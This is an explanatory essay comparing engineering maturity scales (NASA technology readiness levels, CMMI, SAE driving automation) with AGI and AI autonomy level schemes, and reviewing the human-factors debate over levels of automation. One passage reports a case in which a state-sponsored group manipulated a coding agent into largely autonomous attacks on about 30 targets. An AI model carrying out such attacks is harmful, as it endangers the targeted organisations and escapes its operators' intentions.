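# Engineering maturity ladders as models for AGI levels

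## What maturity ladders are and how AGI levels resemble them

A maturity ladder is an ordered set of levels, each with stated conditions, for describing how far a technology, organisation or system has progressed. Engineers have used them since the 1970s. NASA rates the readiness of space technology from 1 to 9, software contractors hold ratings from 1 to 5 for their working methods, and carmakers classify driver-assistance and self-driving features from 0 to 5. Since 2023, AI developers have drawn up their own ladders to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and beyond.

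AGI, in the broad sense, is an AI system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Definitions differ, and OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). A program that reasons as well as most people but needs someone to supervise every step could meet the broad definition and still not meet OpenAI's.

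### Three engineering ladders

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate the maturity of a single technology. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, Stan Sadin, a researcher at the agency, came up with a seven-level scale in 1974, but the levels had no formal definitions until 1989. NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s, and industry and other government bodies adopted them, some with definitions adapted to their needs.

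Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, a NASA white paper, gave each of the nine levels a short definition and an example. A level records what engineers have built and where they have tested it. In one of his examples, a new solar-cell material is at TRL 5 when engineers have made it into an actual array, joined the array to power supplies and a supporting structure, and tested the whole in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. At TRL 9 the finished system has flown successful missions. The rating belongs to one design and does not pass to its successor. NASA gives the case of the space shuttle's fuel cells: if an engineer proposes a major improvement, the new idea starts at TRL 1 while the old design stays at TRL 9. (Mankins is less strict, and has an upgrade start again at whatever level is appropriate.)

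The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) rates how an organisation works. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the US Department of Defense, which wanted to judge software contractors before hiring them. The institute published the first full version in 1991. Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which also covers other engineering work, replaced it in the early 2000s. At level 1, a project's outcome depends on who happens to be working on it. At level 2, projects plan and track their work. At level 3, the whole organisation draws on a common set of processes. At level 4, it controls those processes with statistics, and at level 5, it uses the measurements to keep improving them. An appraisal team determines the rating by examining documents and interviewing staff. The team does not test the product, so a highly rated organisation can still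 deliver bad software.

SAE J3016 rates how a human and a machine divide the work of driving. SAE International, an association of engineers, issued it in January 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a joint product with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The level follows from what the designers intend a feature to do:

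- At level 1 the feature controls either steering or speed for a sustained period, and the human does the rest.
- At level 2 it controls both, while the human watches the road and responds to what happens there.
- At level 3 it does the watching and responding too, but a human must stand ready for the fallback, that is, to take over when the system fails or leaves the conditions that its designers planned for.
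- At level 4 the system handles the fallback itself, still within set conditions.
- At level 5 it can drive anywhere a typically skilled human reasonably could.

SAE International's levels of driving automation apply to individual features rather than whole cars. In one SAE example, a single car has cruise control at level 1, highway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4. The level also doesn't depend on how well anyone performs their role. Someone who stops watching the road while using level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, even though they are neglecting it.

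| Level | TRL (one technology) | CMMI (an organisation's processes) | SAE J3016 (a driving feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | No driving automation |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Initial | Driver assistance |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Managed | Partial driving automation |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Defined | Conditional driving automation |
| 4 | Component validated in the laboratory | Quantitatively managed | High driving automation |
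| 5 | Component validated in a relevant environment | Optimizing | Full driving automation |
| 6 | Model or prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | – | – |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in space | – | – |
| 8 | Finished system qualified by test and demonstration | – | – |
| 9 | System proven in successful missions | – | – |

The same number can mean different stages of development in different columns. For example, a technology at TRL 3 is still a laboratory result, while a car feature at SAE level 3 may be on sale.

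### The Google DeepMind levels

The best-known ladder for AGI comes from *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. It ranks AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do, and is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

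| Level | Performance | Narrow: examples | General: status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | People working through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa | Not achieved |
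| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | Not achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The Go program AlphaGo | Not achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Not achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

Earlier versions of the paper used the name "Virtuoso" for level 4, and many later accounts still do. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with the prose of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a general level, a system must perform at that level on most tasks, but not necessarily all. Morris and colleagues regard Competent AGI as closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

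The placements in the table are the researchers' own estimates, and the reasoning behind them can be loose. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but Expert means the 90th percentile of people who can draw, not of people in general. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users find it hard to write instructions that get its best results.

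Six principles lie behind the scheme. Morris and colleagues drew them from a review of nine existing definitions of AGI.

1. What counts is a system's capabilities and not the processes that produce them. A system need not think as humans do, or be conscious, to qualify.
2. A definition should take in both generality and performance, and measure each separately.
3. The tasks that matter are cognitive and metacognitive, the metacognitive ones being abilities such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Control of a physical body adds to a system's generality but is not a requirement.
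4. Potential is enough. A system that could do a task at a given level has reached that level, whether or not anyone deploys it.
5. Tests should have ecological validity, which means that they should resemble tasks people value in real life.
6. A definition should mark stages along the path to AGI and not only the endpoint.

Under the fourth principle, this ladder rates systems on their potential, whereas a technology reaches TRL 9 on NASA's ladder only after it has flown. Morris and colleagues chose not to require deployment because legal, ethical and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use, and those obstacles are not evidence about its capabilities. As a result, a system's level in their scheme, however high, does not show that it has worked in service.

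Other researchers have objected to treating generality as two-valued. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, they base the levels on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. The objection is reasonable because, with only two columns, a system that handles ten unrelated professions gets the same label as one that handles a thousand, and progress between them does not show.

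Google DeepMind has since moved somewhat away from levels. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, proposed a different measure, the cognitive profile, which divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test a system on each faculty and report the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms, giving ten scores but no overall level. The sample would be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 table uses skilled adults. Half of the people in such a sample may be unable to read a contract or debug a program at all, so on specialised work its 50th percentile is a much lower standard than the 50th percentile in the 2023 table. Anyone who translates a profile into a level will have to correct for that difference.

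### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented its own ladder at a staff meeting on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*, executives and other senior leaders had put the ladder together, and the company considered it a work in progress and would seek feedback on it from employees, investors and its board.

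OpenAI's scale has five levels. Chatbots (level 1) can hold a conversation. Reasoners (level 2) can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Agents (level 3) can act on a user's behalf for several days. Innovators (level 4) can aid in invention, and Organizations (level 5) can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to reaching level 2.

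Each of OpenAI's levels describes a new kind of activity, whereas Morris and colleagues measure every system on the same two dimensions. This makes OpenAI's list easier to remember but harder to apply, because it specifies that an Agent works for days but not how often it must succeed, or at what. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* raised a similar doubt at the time, that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI itself. Goldman pointed out that the term AGI appears nowhere in the five levels. OpenAI might claim AGI at level 5, or at level 4 if an AI helped to cure cancer, and the list has no criterion for choosing between them.

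### Borrowing and resemblance

Engineers sometimes record where a ladder came from. SAE International says it "largely adopted" its driving levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, and it lists its changes, the biggest of which was adding a sixth level for full automation. The AGI ladders have no equally exact record of their origins.

There is still good evidence that the Google DeepMind scheme drew on J3016. Under their sixth principle, Morris and colleagues cite the driving levels as their precedent, arguing that a standard set of levels had made it possible to discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars clearly. In the preprint's abstract, they also hoped that their framework would be useful "in an analogous way to the levels of autonomous driving". When Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) published the work as *Position* in the proceedings of a machine-learning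 conference, they still promised a common language for comparing models in the abstract but no longer mentioned driving there.

Morris and colleagues credit J3016 with the idea of a shared vocabulary, but their levels differ from SAE's in content. SAE's levels depend on how work is divided between human and machine, not on performance percentiles. The two schemes are similar in form, since both have six levels numbered from 0 to 5, with no automation or AI at level 0. Morris and colleagues also have a separate table of six autonomy levels, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. This table is closer to J3016 in substance because it also concerns the division of work.

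J3016 is also a strange precedent for a measure of progress. SAE International describes its level assignments as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers label different arrangements without ranking them. A level 2 feature that works everywhere may be a greater technical feat than a level 4 feature confined to one car park. The same document does refer to a "step-wise progression through the levels", and its list runs from "no" to "full" automation, so it is understandable that readers see a ladder. But Morris and colleagues want their levels to track how far a technology has come, which is what NASA designed TRLs to do.

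"Levels of AGI" does not mention TRLs, and its reference list has nothing on technology readiness, the CMM or CMMI. The list does include J3016, older work on levels of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and others, and a manual on biosafety levels, which the paper cites as the inspiration for the AI company Anthropic's safety levels. NASA appears in the list as host of the 1978 conference where Sheridan and two co-authors presented a paper on controlling undersea vehicles.

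The evidence that OpenAI borrowed from any earlier scheme is even weaker. Axios compared the company's five levels with schemes for self-driving vehicles, while Bloomberg made that comparison only for Google DeepMind's levels. Neither report attributes the comparison to OpenAI or mentions TRLs or CMMI, and no source found so far documents that either AI developer drew on those two ladders. The resemblance may well arise simply because people tend to number the stages of long, uncertain progress when they describe it to outsiders.

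### What made the older ladders usable

A level number is of little use on its own. People can act on a TRL or CMMI rating mainly because of four things: the test conditions, who awards the level, the domain in which it holds and the consequences that follow from it. No single engineering ladder is strong on all four.

TRLs are strongest in how they specify test conditions. The same component moves from TRL 4 to TRL 5 when engineers test it outside the laboratory in a relevant environment, one that reproduces the most important stresses of real use. Mankins insists that the test take place in space if no other environment is relevant. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, specify percentiles but propose no benchmark, and it is unclear what a relevant environment would be for a system that is supposed to do almost anything.

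An appraisal team determines a CMMI rating. Under J3016, by contrast, the manufacturer determines the level of its own feature. Similarly, OpenAI's executives rated their own company when they told employees it was at level 1. Burnell and colleagues propose having an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results. It is still unclear whether AI developers would accept an outside judge and who could be one.

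A driving level also needs a statement of the conditions in which it applies, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide on the website NewlyPossible.org, describes the level and the domain together as the developer's promise to the public. Morris and colleagues expect general systems to have uneven abilities, so that one at Emerging overall might be Competent or even Expert at some tasks. An AGI level may therefore need a similar statement, even though the word "general" seems to make one unnecessary. It is unclear whether a developer can claim a general level and still say honestly where the system fails.

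Consequences are the least clear-cut of the four. SAE International calls its levels descriptive and technical, not normative or legal, but lawmakers have used them anyway. Buyers have made CMMI ratings a condition for bidding on contracts. In AI, the clearest consequence in July 2024 was tied to the term "AGI", which was not a level on OpenAI's own ladder. Goldman reported that, under OpenAI's structure at that time, its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not extend to such a system. A great deal of money therefore depended on that threshold. The designers of AGI ladders have mostly left it to others to decide what ought to follow when a system reaches a given level, and for whom.

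## From levels of automation to levels of AI autonomy

Scales that divide work between a person and a machine are older than SAE J3016 and come from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a list of what people do better (exercising judgment, reasoning inductively) and what machines do better (responding quickly, applying great force smoothly). Engineers could use it to assign each function to a person or a machine. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed levels of automation in 1978 to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

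### Ten levels for undersea work

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked alone at those depths, so the practical question was how to combine human and computer control. In an experimental system at Sheridan and Verplank's MIT laboratory, an operator could guide an arm by hand or store a sequence of commands for the computer to run, such as those for taking a nut off a bolt. The operator could take back control immediately by pulling on the control stick.

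Their scale has ten levels. Later writers usually quote it in a shortened wording from 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
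7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The steps differ in kind. Levels 2 to 4 vary in how many options the computer presents, levels 5 and 6 in whether the human must approve an action or can only veto it, and levels 7 to 9 in what the computer tells the human afterwards. A computer at level 8 reports less than one at level 7 but has no more freedom to act.

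Critics also complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, though *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that the original paper was never meant to provide any.

### Four stages instead of one number

The 1978 scale deals almost entirely with a single decision and what follows from it. It leaves out who gathered the information and who interpreted it.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each of their levels shares those functions differently between human and computer. Thirty people worked through simulations at various levels, and the automation sometimes failed. In normal operation, performance improved most when the computer implemented the chosen option, but people then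 recovered less well when the automation failed. Performance was worse when human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone, so it did not rise steadily from level to level.

A year later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed the version that most later work builds on (*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, 2000). They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. They divided these functions into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system has a profile of four levels.

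An email assistant makes a simple example. At the acquisition stage it scans the inbox and chooses which messages to show. At the analysis stage it summarises a thread and works out that a client wants to move a meeting. It then decides whether to accept the new time, and finally it sends the reply and changes the calendar. Now compare two such assistants:

| Stage | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
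| Information acquisition | High: scans all mail and hides what seems unimportant | Low: receives only the messages the user forwards |
| Information analysis | High: summarises and ranks the rest by urgency | Low: the user explains what each message is about |
| Decision and action selection | Low: the user decides how to respond | High: chooses the response |
| Action implementation | Low: the user writes and sends it | High: sends it without asking |

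On the 1978 scale, A would be near the bottom and B at level 7 or above. Averaging the four stages would give them the same score. A's user would not learn from either result that a legal notice might be among the hidden messages. That user makes every decision, but only about mail that the assistant has let through. B's user knows what mail came in but may be surprised by what the assistant sent. These risks call for different precautions, such as regularly checking the hidden mail for A and adding an approval step for B.

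### How the driving levels took shape

Driving scales took another route. In 2012 a project group at BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, defined five degrees of automation in a report on the legal consequences of automated vehicles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a five-level scale of its own in May 2013. The first edition of J3016 followed in January 2014. The closest equivalents are:

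| SAE J3016 (2014) | BASt (2012) | NHTSA (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No automation | Driver only | 0, No automation |
| 1, Driver assistance | Assisted | 1, Function-specific automation |
| 2, Partial automation | Partially automated | 2, Combined function automation |
| 3, Conditional automation | Highly automated | 3, Limited self-driving automation |
| 4, High automation | Fully automated | 4, Full self-driving automation |
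| 5, Full automation | – | 4, Full self-driving automation |

*An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) reproduces one of J3016's guiding principles, which was to stay consistent with prior art as far as practicable. SAE International acknowledges its debt to Germany's BASt; NHTSA contributed less. The first edition of J3016 compared its levels with those of both agencies, and NHTSA replaced its own scale with SAE's in 2016. The changes of name can mislead readers, because a "highly automated" car is at level 3 in BASt's scheme, while a car with "high automation" is at level 4 in SAE's.

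J3016 can use a single number because driving is one task whose parts pass to the car in a fairly natural order. No carmaker sells a feature that handles the fallback while the human steers. Office work has no such order, as the two email assistants show.

People copied the format anyway. Eliot lists a six-level scheme for medical robots and a seven-level one for virtual assistants, and adds seven levels for legal reasoning by AI. *Transparency in Language Generation* (Edwards, Perrone and Doyle, 2020) adapts the SAE levels to text so that readers know how much of it a machine produced. One of its examples is an interview that a journalist at *The Economist* conducted with GPT-2, an early language model. The interview looked like the work of an autonomous machine, but the paper rates it level 3 because the journalist picked the answers from several candidates. With the same model, the level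 would have been higher if the journalist had printed the first answers. The paper also warns that a higher level doesn't necessarily mean better text.

### Autonomy levels for AI

In their autonomy table, Morris and colleagues separate what an AI system can do from how people choose to work with it. For each way of working, they estimate the capability level at which people are likely to adopt it successfully, and give examples of the risks.

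| Autonomy level | Example | Likely from | Risks include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Sketching with pencil on paper | – | Those that already exist |
| 1, AI as a tool | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2, AI as a consultant | Summarising documents on request | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3, AI as a collaborator | Training with a chess program that analyses play | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person |
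| 4, AI as an expert | AI leading work on a scientific problem, with human guidance | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5, AI as an agent | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues call the older scales, including those of 1978 and 2000, "computer-centric" because they rank systems by how much control the designer gives up to the computer. Their own levels describe styles of interaction between people and AI. This contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since the approving, vetoing and being informed in the older scales are also styles of interaction, and the new table still runs from a human who does everything to an AI that works without people. The real novelty is the link to capability and the advice that goes with it. Greater capability "unlocks" a higher autonomy level, but designers need not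 use it. A learner driver should perhaps practise in a car with no automation even when self-driving cars are everywhere, and the owner of an AGI might reasonably run it at different levels for different purposes.

Developers have given AI systems a high degree of autonomy before those systems reached the capability level that is supposed to unlock it. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 targets. The agent carried out some 80–90% of the operation by itself, a degree of independence that the 2023 scheme associates with Exceptional AGI. Morris and colleagues could reply that their level 5 implies an agent that acts in line with human intentions and knows when to consult people, which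 this one plainly did not. But then the level describes how well an agent uses its autonomy as well as how much it has, and the scale cannot classify a badly behaved agent with no supervision.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid that difficulty by treating autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They name each level after the role left to the user:

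- As an operator (level 1), the user directs everything and the agent acts on command.
- As a collaborator (level 2), the user plans and works jointly with the agent.
- As a consultant (level 3), the user supplies expertise and preferences when the agent, which leads, asks for them.
- As an approver (level 4), the user hears from the agent only when it needs permission in specified risky situations.
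- As an observer (level 5), the user can only monitor.

The two schemes use the word "consultant" differently. In the Google DeepMind table, the AI is the consultant and the human is in charge, while in Feng and colleagues' scheme the human is the consultant and the agent is in charge.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state an agent's level, and Liu and colleagues already use the levels to sort companies' agents into three risk tiers, with levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. They also score each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the number of systems it can reach, and a single 3 makes the agent high-risk. So an agent with irreversible actions is high-risk even if its user directs every step. Most of the information is in the eleven scores other than autonomy, and the five-level scale adds little because an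 agent at level 5 will usually score a 3 for autonomy anyway.

### The case against levels

The most prominent official rejection of levels of autonomy came from the US Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. In a 2012 report on autonomy in military systems, it advised the Department of Defense to stop trying to define them. The board thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the people in charge. It also objected that a mission involves many functions at once, some delegated and some not, and that the split changes during the mission. It proposed that designers instead specify who makes which decisions, at which echelon of command and in which phase of the mission, and what the trade-offs are.

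Two years later Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published the best evidence in favour of levels, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at 0. A condition counted as more automated if it had a higher level at the same stage, automated a later stage, or both. They then calculated the correlation, from −1 to +1, between each outcome and the ranking.

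Routine performance improved with more automation (0.51). Workload fell (−0.24), but that result was not statistically significant. When the automation failed completely and people had to do the job by hand, those who had relied on more of it did worse (−0.34). They also understood less of what was going on (−0.29). Lisanne Bainbridge had described this irony of automation in 1983. Onnasch and colleagues added that harm was most likely at roughly the point where a design moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the email example, that is the move from summarising a thread to choosing the reply.

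None of the 18 experiments compared systems like assistants A and B, where one has high automation at an early stage and the other has it at a late stage. Onnasch and colleagues did not believe that anyone could rank such a pair. So even the strongest evidence for a scale of "more" and "less" automation comes from the cases that are easiest to rank.

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the dispute. It opened with a paper by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author from 1999 (EE World Online, *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*). Kaber admitted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but he wanted to refine the idea rather than drop it. He argued that levels were handy, that designers had nothing better, and that SAE's adoption of a set for driving suggested practitioners found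 them useful. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended stages and levels, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were ready to abandon the levels. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone other than students. In those four, more automation was associated with better routine performance among airline pilots, worse performance among military personnel working outside their speciality, and no difference in the other two. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers had measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. Automation made no difference to routine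 performance and improved the operators' awareness of the situation, the reverse of the meta-analysis's overall finding.

This evidence is damaging but doesn't refute the trade-off, because five experiments, with only one result on failures, can't establish that it disappears among professionals. They do show how little anyone knew about the trade-off outside the laboratory.

Jamieson and Skraaning also had evidence from practice. According to a working group report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines had written policies that defined flight deck automation as a simple hierarchy of levels, but later dropped the definitions. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations do not form a hierarchy. In oil drilling, a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody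 said yes. The workshop response is weak evidence, and the airlines' experience counts for more because they had tried levels in daily operation before abandoning them.

### What carries over to AI agents

The airlines' objection applies to AI agents almost unchanged. A company might let a coding agent read every file and edit most of them freely, require approval before it installs software, and bar it from customer data. These permissions are separate, much like the switches on a flight deck, so under Feng and colleagues' scheme the same user would be an observer for one action and an approver for the next. The Defense Science Board's complaint about changes over time also applies, since a user may watch an agent closely in the morning and leave it running overnight. The Board's complaint that levels focus on the computer applies less to schemes that define each level by the human's role.

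Predictions are a weaker point. Morris and colleagues match each autonomy level with risks, such as over-trust at level 2 and misalignment at level 5. These risks are plausible, but the case for them rests on argument and examples rather than on anything like the 18 experiments, and human factors researchers still disagree about what those experiments proved. The meta-analysis does give some reason to expect that people who let an agent choose their actions will cope worse when it stops working. However, it measured complete breakdowns, after which people knew they had to take over. If an agent keeps working but does the wrong thing, its user has to notice the error before they can respond to it.

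The criticism that levels do not help designers matters less here, because a buyer or regulator usually wants to know only whether a person must approve an action before an agent takes it. They can learn this from a level if the developer states one separately for each kind of action, such as "approver" for payments and "observer" for calendar changes. But the ladder then no longer gives a single overall number, which is what made ladders attractive to advertisers and lawmakers.

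## Test conditions: how technology readiness levels are earned

Engineers have to earn a technology readiness level by testing, whereas a designer can choose an AI agent's autonomy level by deciding which actions a person must approve.

### Environments and evidence

*NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's rules for systems engineering, describes three kinds of test environment. A laboratory environment reproduces none of the conditions in which the product will work, so a test there can show only that the basic principle is sound. A relevant environment reproduces only the conditions that stress the new technology most. The operational environment is where the finished product will work, which is space for spacecraft hardware and the platform it runs on for software. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) adds a flight qualification environment,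 in which ground facilities simulate flight conditions with a safety margin.

| TRL | Where the test takes place | What engineers test | Evidence NASA asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Laboratory | A rough working model, or breadboard, that need not have the right size or shape | Results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the likely relevant environment |
| 5 | Relevant environment | A closer model, or brassboard, with realistic supporting equipment | Results that agree with predictions, and an account of how they should scale up |
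| 6 | Relevant environment | A high-fidelity prototype of the system or a major part of it | Results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | Operational environment | A high-fidelity prototype or engineering unit | Results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Qualification tests for the intended environment | The final product | Results that confirm predictions |
| 9 | An actual mission | The final product | Records of how the mission went |

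Before TRL 4, the evidence is mostly on paper. It consists of peer-reviewed research at TRL 1, a written description of an application at TRL 2, and results that confirm predictions about key parameters at TRL 3.

The last column barely changes between TRL 4 and TRL 7. At each of these levels, engineers must predict how the device will perform and then show that it performs that way. Strictly speaking, a device that performed better than predicted would also fail the criterion. This makes sense for space technology, because engineers who can't explain a result on Earth have no grounds for relying on it in space.

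One of NASA's examples shows how few conditions a relevant environment can include. Engineers want to build a six-metre space telescope that works at 30 kelvin, or about −243 °C. To reach TRL 5, they make one-metre mirrors from several materials, test them at that temperature and extrapolate the results to the full-sized mirror. The test includes the cold because it determines which material will work, but leaves out most of the other conditions a telescope meets in space.

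A TRL also applies to a particular use. Beauchamp and Frerking point out that engineers always assess it against requirements, which can come from a general class of missions at the low levels but must come from a specific mission from TRL 6. A technology that qualifies for Earth orbit does not automatically qualify for the surface of Mars. Under NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook, reused equipment drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5 if both the surrounding design and the environment have changed, at least until engineers have shown that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones.

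Other space agencies use much the same scale. ECSS (2017), which writes standards for European space projects, published a handbook on applying it, and the European standard adopts the international one, ISO 16290, with as few changes as possible. But the terms for test environments are easy to confuse, even within NASA. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a web page from NASA's Earth Science Technology Office, requires an operational environment in its definition of TRL 6 and a relevant environment in the hardware description beside it. NPR 7123.1D, which prevails where NASA documents conflict, requires a relevant environment for TRL 6.

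The scale fits software less well than hardware. NPR 7123.1D describes each level for software, but NASA left software out of the assessment guide that Beauchamp and Frerking present. Beauchamp and Frerking also note that TRLs are not standard among software engineers. Anyone who applies the scale to AI therefore has to use its least settled part.

### One component's route to Mars

Beauchamp and Frerking, who work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, follow one technology, terrain relative navigation, through all nine levels. It lets a descending spacecraft work out its position by matching photographs of the ground to an onboard map. NASA's Perseverance rover needed it because its landing site, Jezero Crater, contains cliffs, rocks and dune fields that a rover could not escape.

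The idea reached TRL 1 in 1989, when a study for a Mars mission explored ways of landing at a precise point. It reached TRL 2 only in 2004, when engineers described the concept, its benefits and the performance they wanted from it. It reached TRL 3 a year later, when they showed through analysis and experiment that a computer could match features in pictures taken during a descent with those in pictures taken from orbit.

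To reach TRL 4, researchers flew a camera and motion sensors on a small research rocket in 2007 to imitate a Mars landing, then ran the navigation software on the recordings. The software performed as they had predicted. The recordings came from a real flight, but the software did not have to process them in real time, which is presumably why this counted as a laboratory result.

By 2013 the team had built the Lander Vision System, which did the matching in real time on prototype computer hardware. It met the processing time limit, and its short-range results scaled well to the team's predictions for the much greater distances of a Mars landing. Beauchamp and Frerking rate this as TRL 5, although the tests they describe again took place in a laboratory. The rating makes sense if the time limit was the most important stress at that stage, but a strict assessor might have required a flight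 test first.

At TRL 6, the team flew the prototype on a helicopter and ran it in real time over many kinds of terrain. NASA expects a new technology to reach this level by a mission's preliminary design review. But a helicopter doesn't descend the way a lander does, and according to JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021), the team still needed to test the system on a rocket.

The prototype flew in 2014 in the Mojave Desert on Xombie, a rocket that takes off and lands vertically. JPL's *NASA Flight Program Tests Mars Lander Vision System* reports that it went up to 325 metres and that its position estimates helped guide the rocket down to a target chosen in advance. On the helicopter, the system had only estimated its position. Nikolas Trawny, a JPL engineer, said the rocket tests had settled nearly all the remaining doubts.

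Beauchamp and Frerking give the rocket flights TRL 7 and date them to 2015, the year of the conference paper about them. This rating is generous, because NASA's definition of TRL 7 requires a test in the operational environment, which for space hardware is space, and the flights took place in the Mojave Desert, in Earth's gravity and air. One could equally call them an unusually good TRL 6. But a literal reading of the definition would have required an enormously expensive trial landing on another planet to settle a doubt about descent that a rocket in California could settle. NASA accepts that such judgement calls are unavoidable, even with clear definitions.

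The final version of the Lander Vision System reached TRL 8 in 2020. JPL had tested the hardware for vacuum, vibration and temperature and had simulated landings in wind, glare and poor light. A copy had also flown on a helicopter over Death Valley, and the results matched the simulation. The system reached TRL 9 on February 18, 2021, when it guided Perseverance to the surface of Mars. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rover landed 5 metres from its target. The requirement was to land within 60 metres. According to *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, engineers had divided those 60 metres in advance among targeting, knowledge and control errors, so they could compare the flight with their predictions as well as with the overall limit.

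The full progression through the levels took 32 years. Some of the ratings are debatable, but anyone who disagrees with one can point to the test behind it and explain what the test lacked.

### Percentiles without a test

The Google DeepMind ladder has no comparable record for a general level, because nobody has settled on a test. Morris and colleagues intended each level to have its own metrics, but they thought a benchmark was too complex to develop in one paper and wanted people from many disciplines and organisations to help build it.

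"Levels of AGI" leaves open which tasks should count and whether a system must pass certain tasks, such as learning a new skill, whatever its other results. It also leaves open whether the people in the comparison group may use tools, including AI tools. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it may be more informative to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none.

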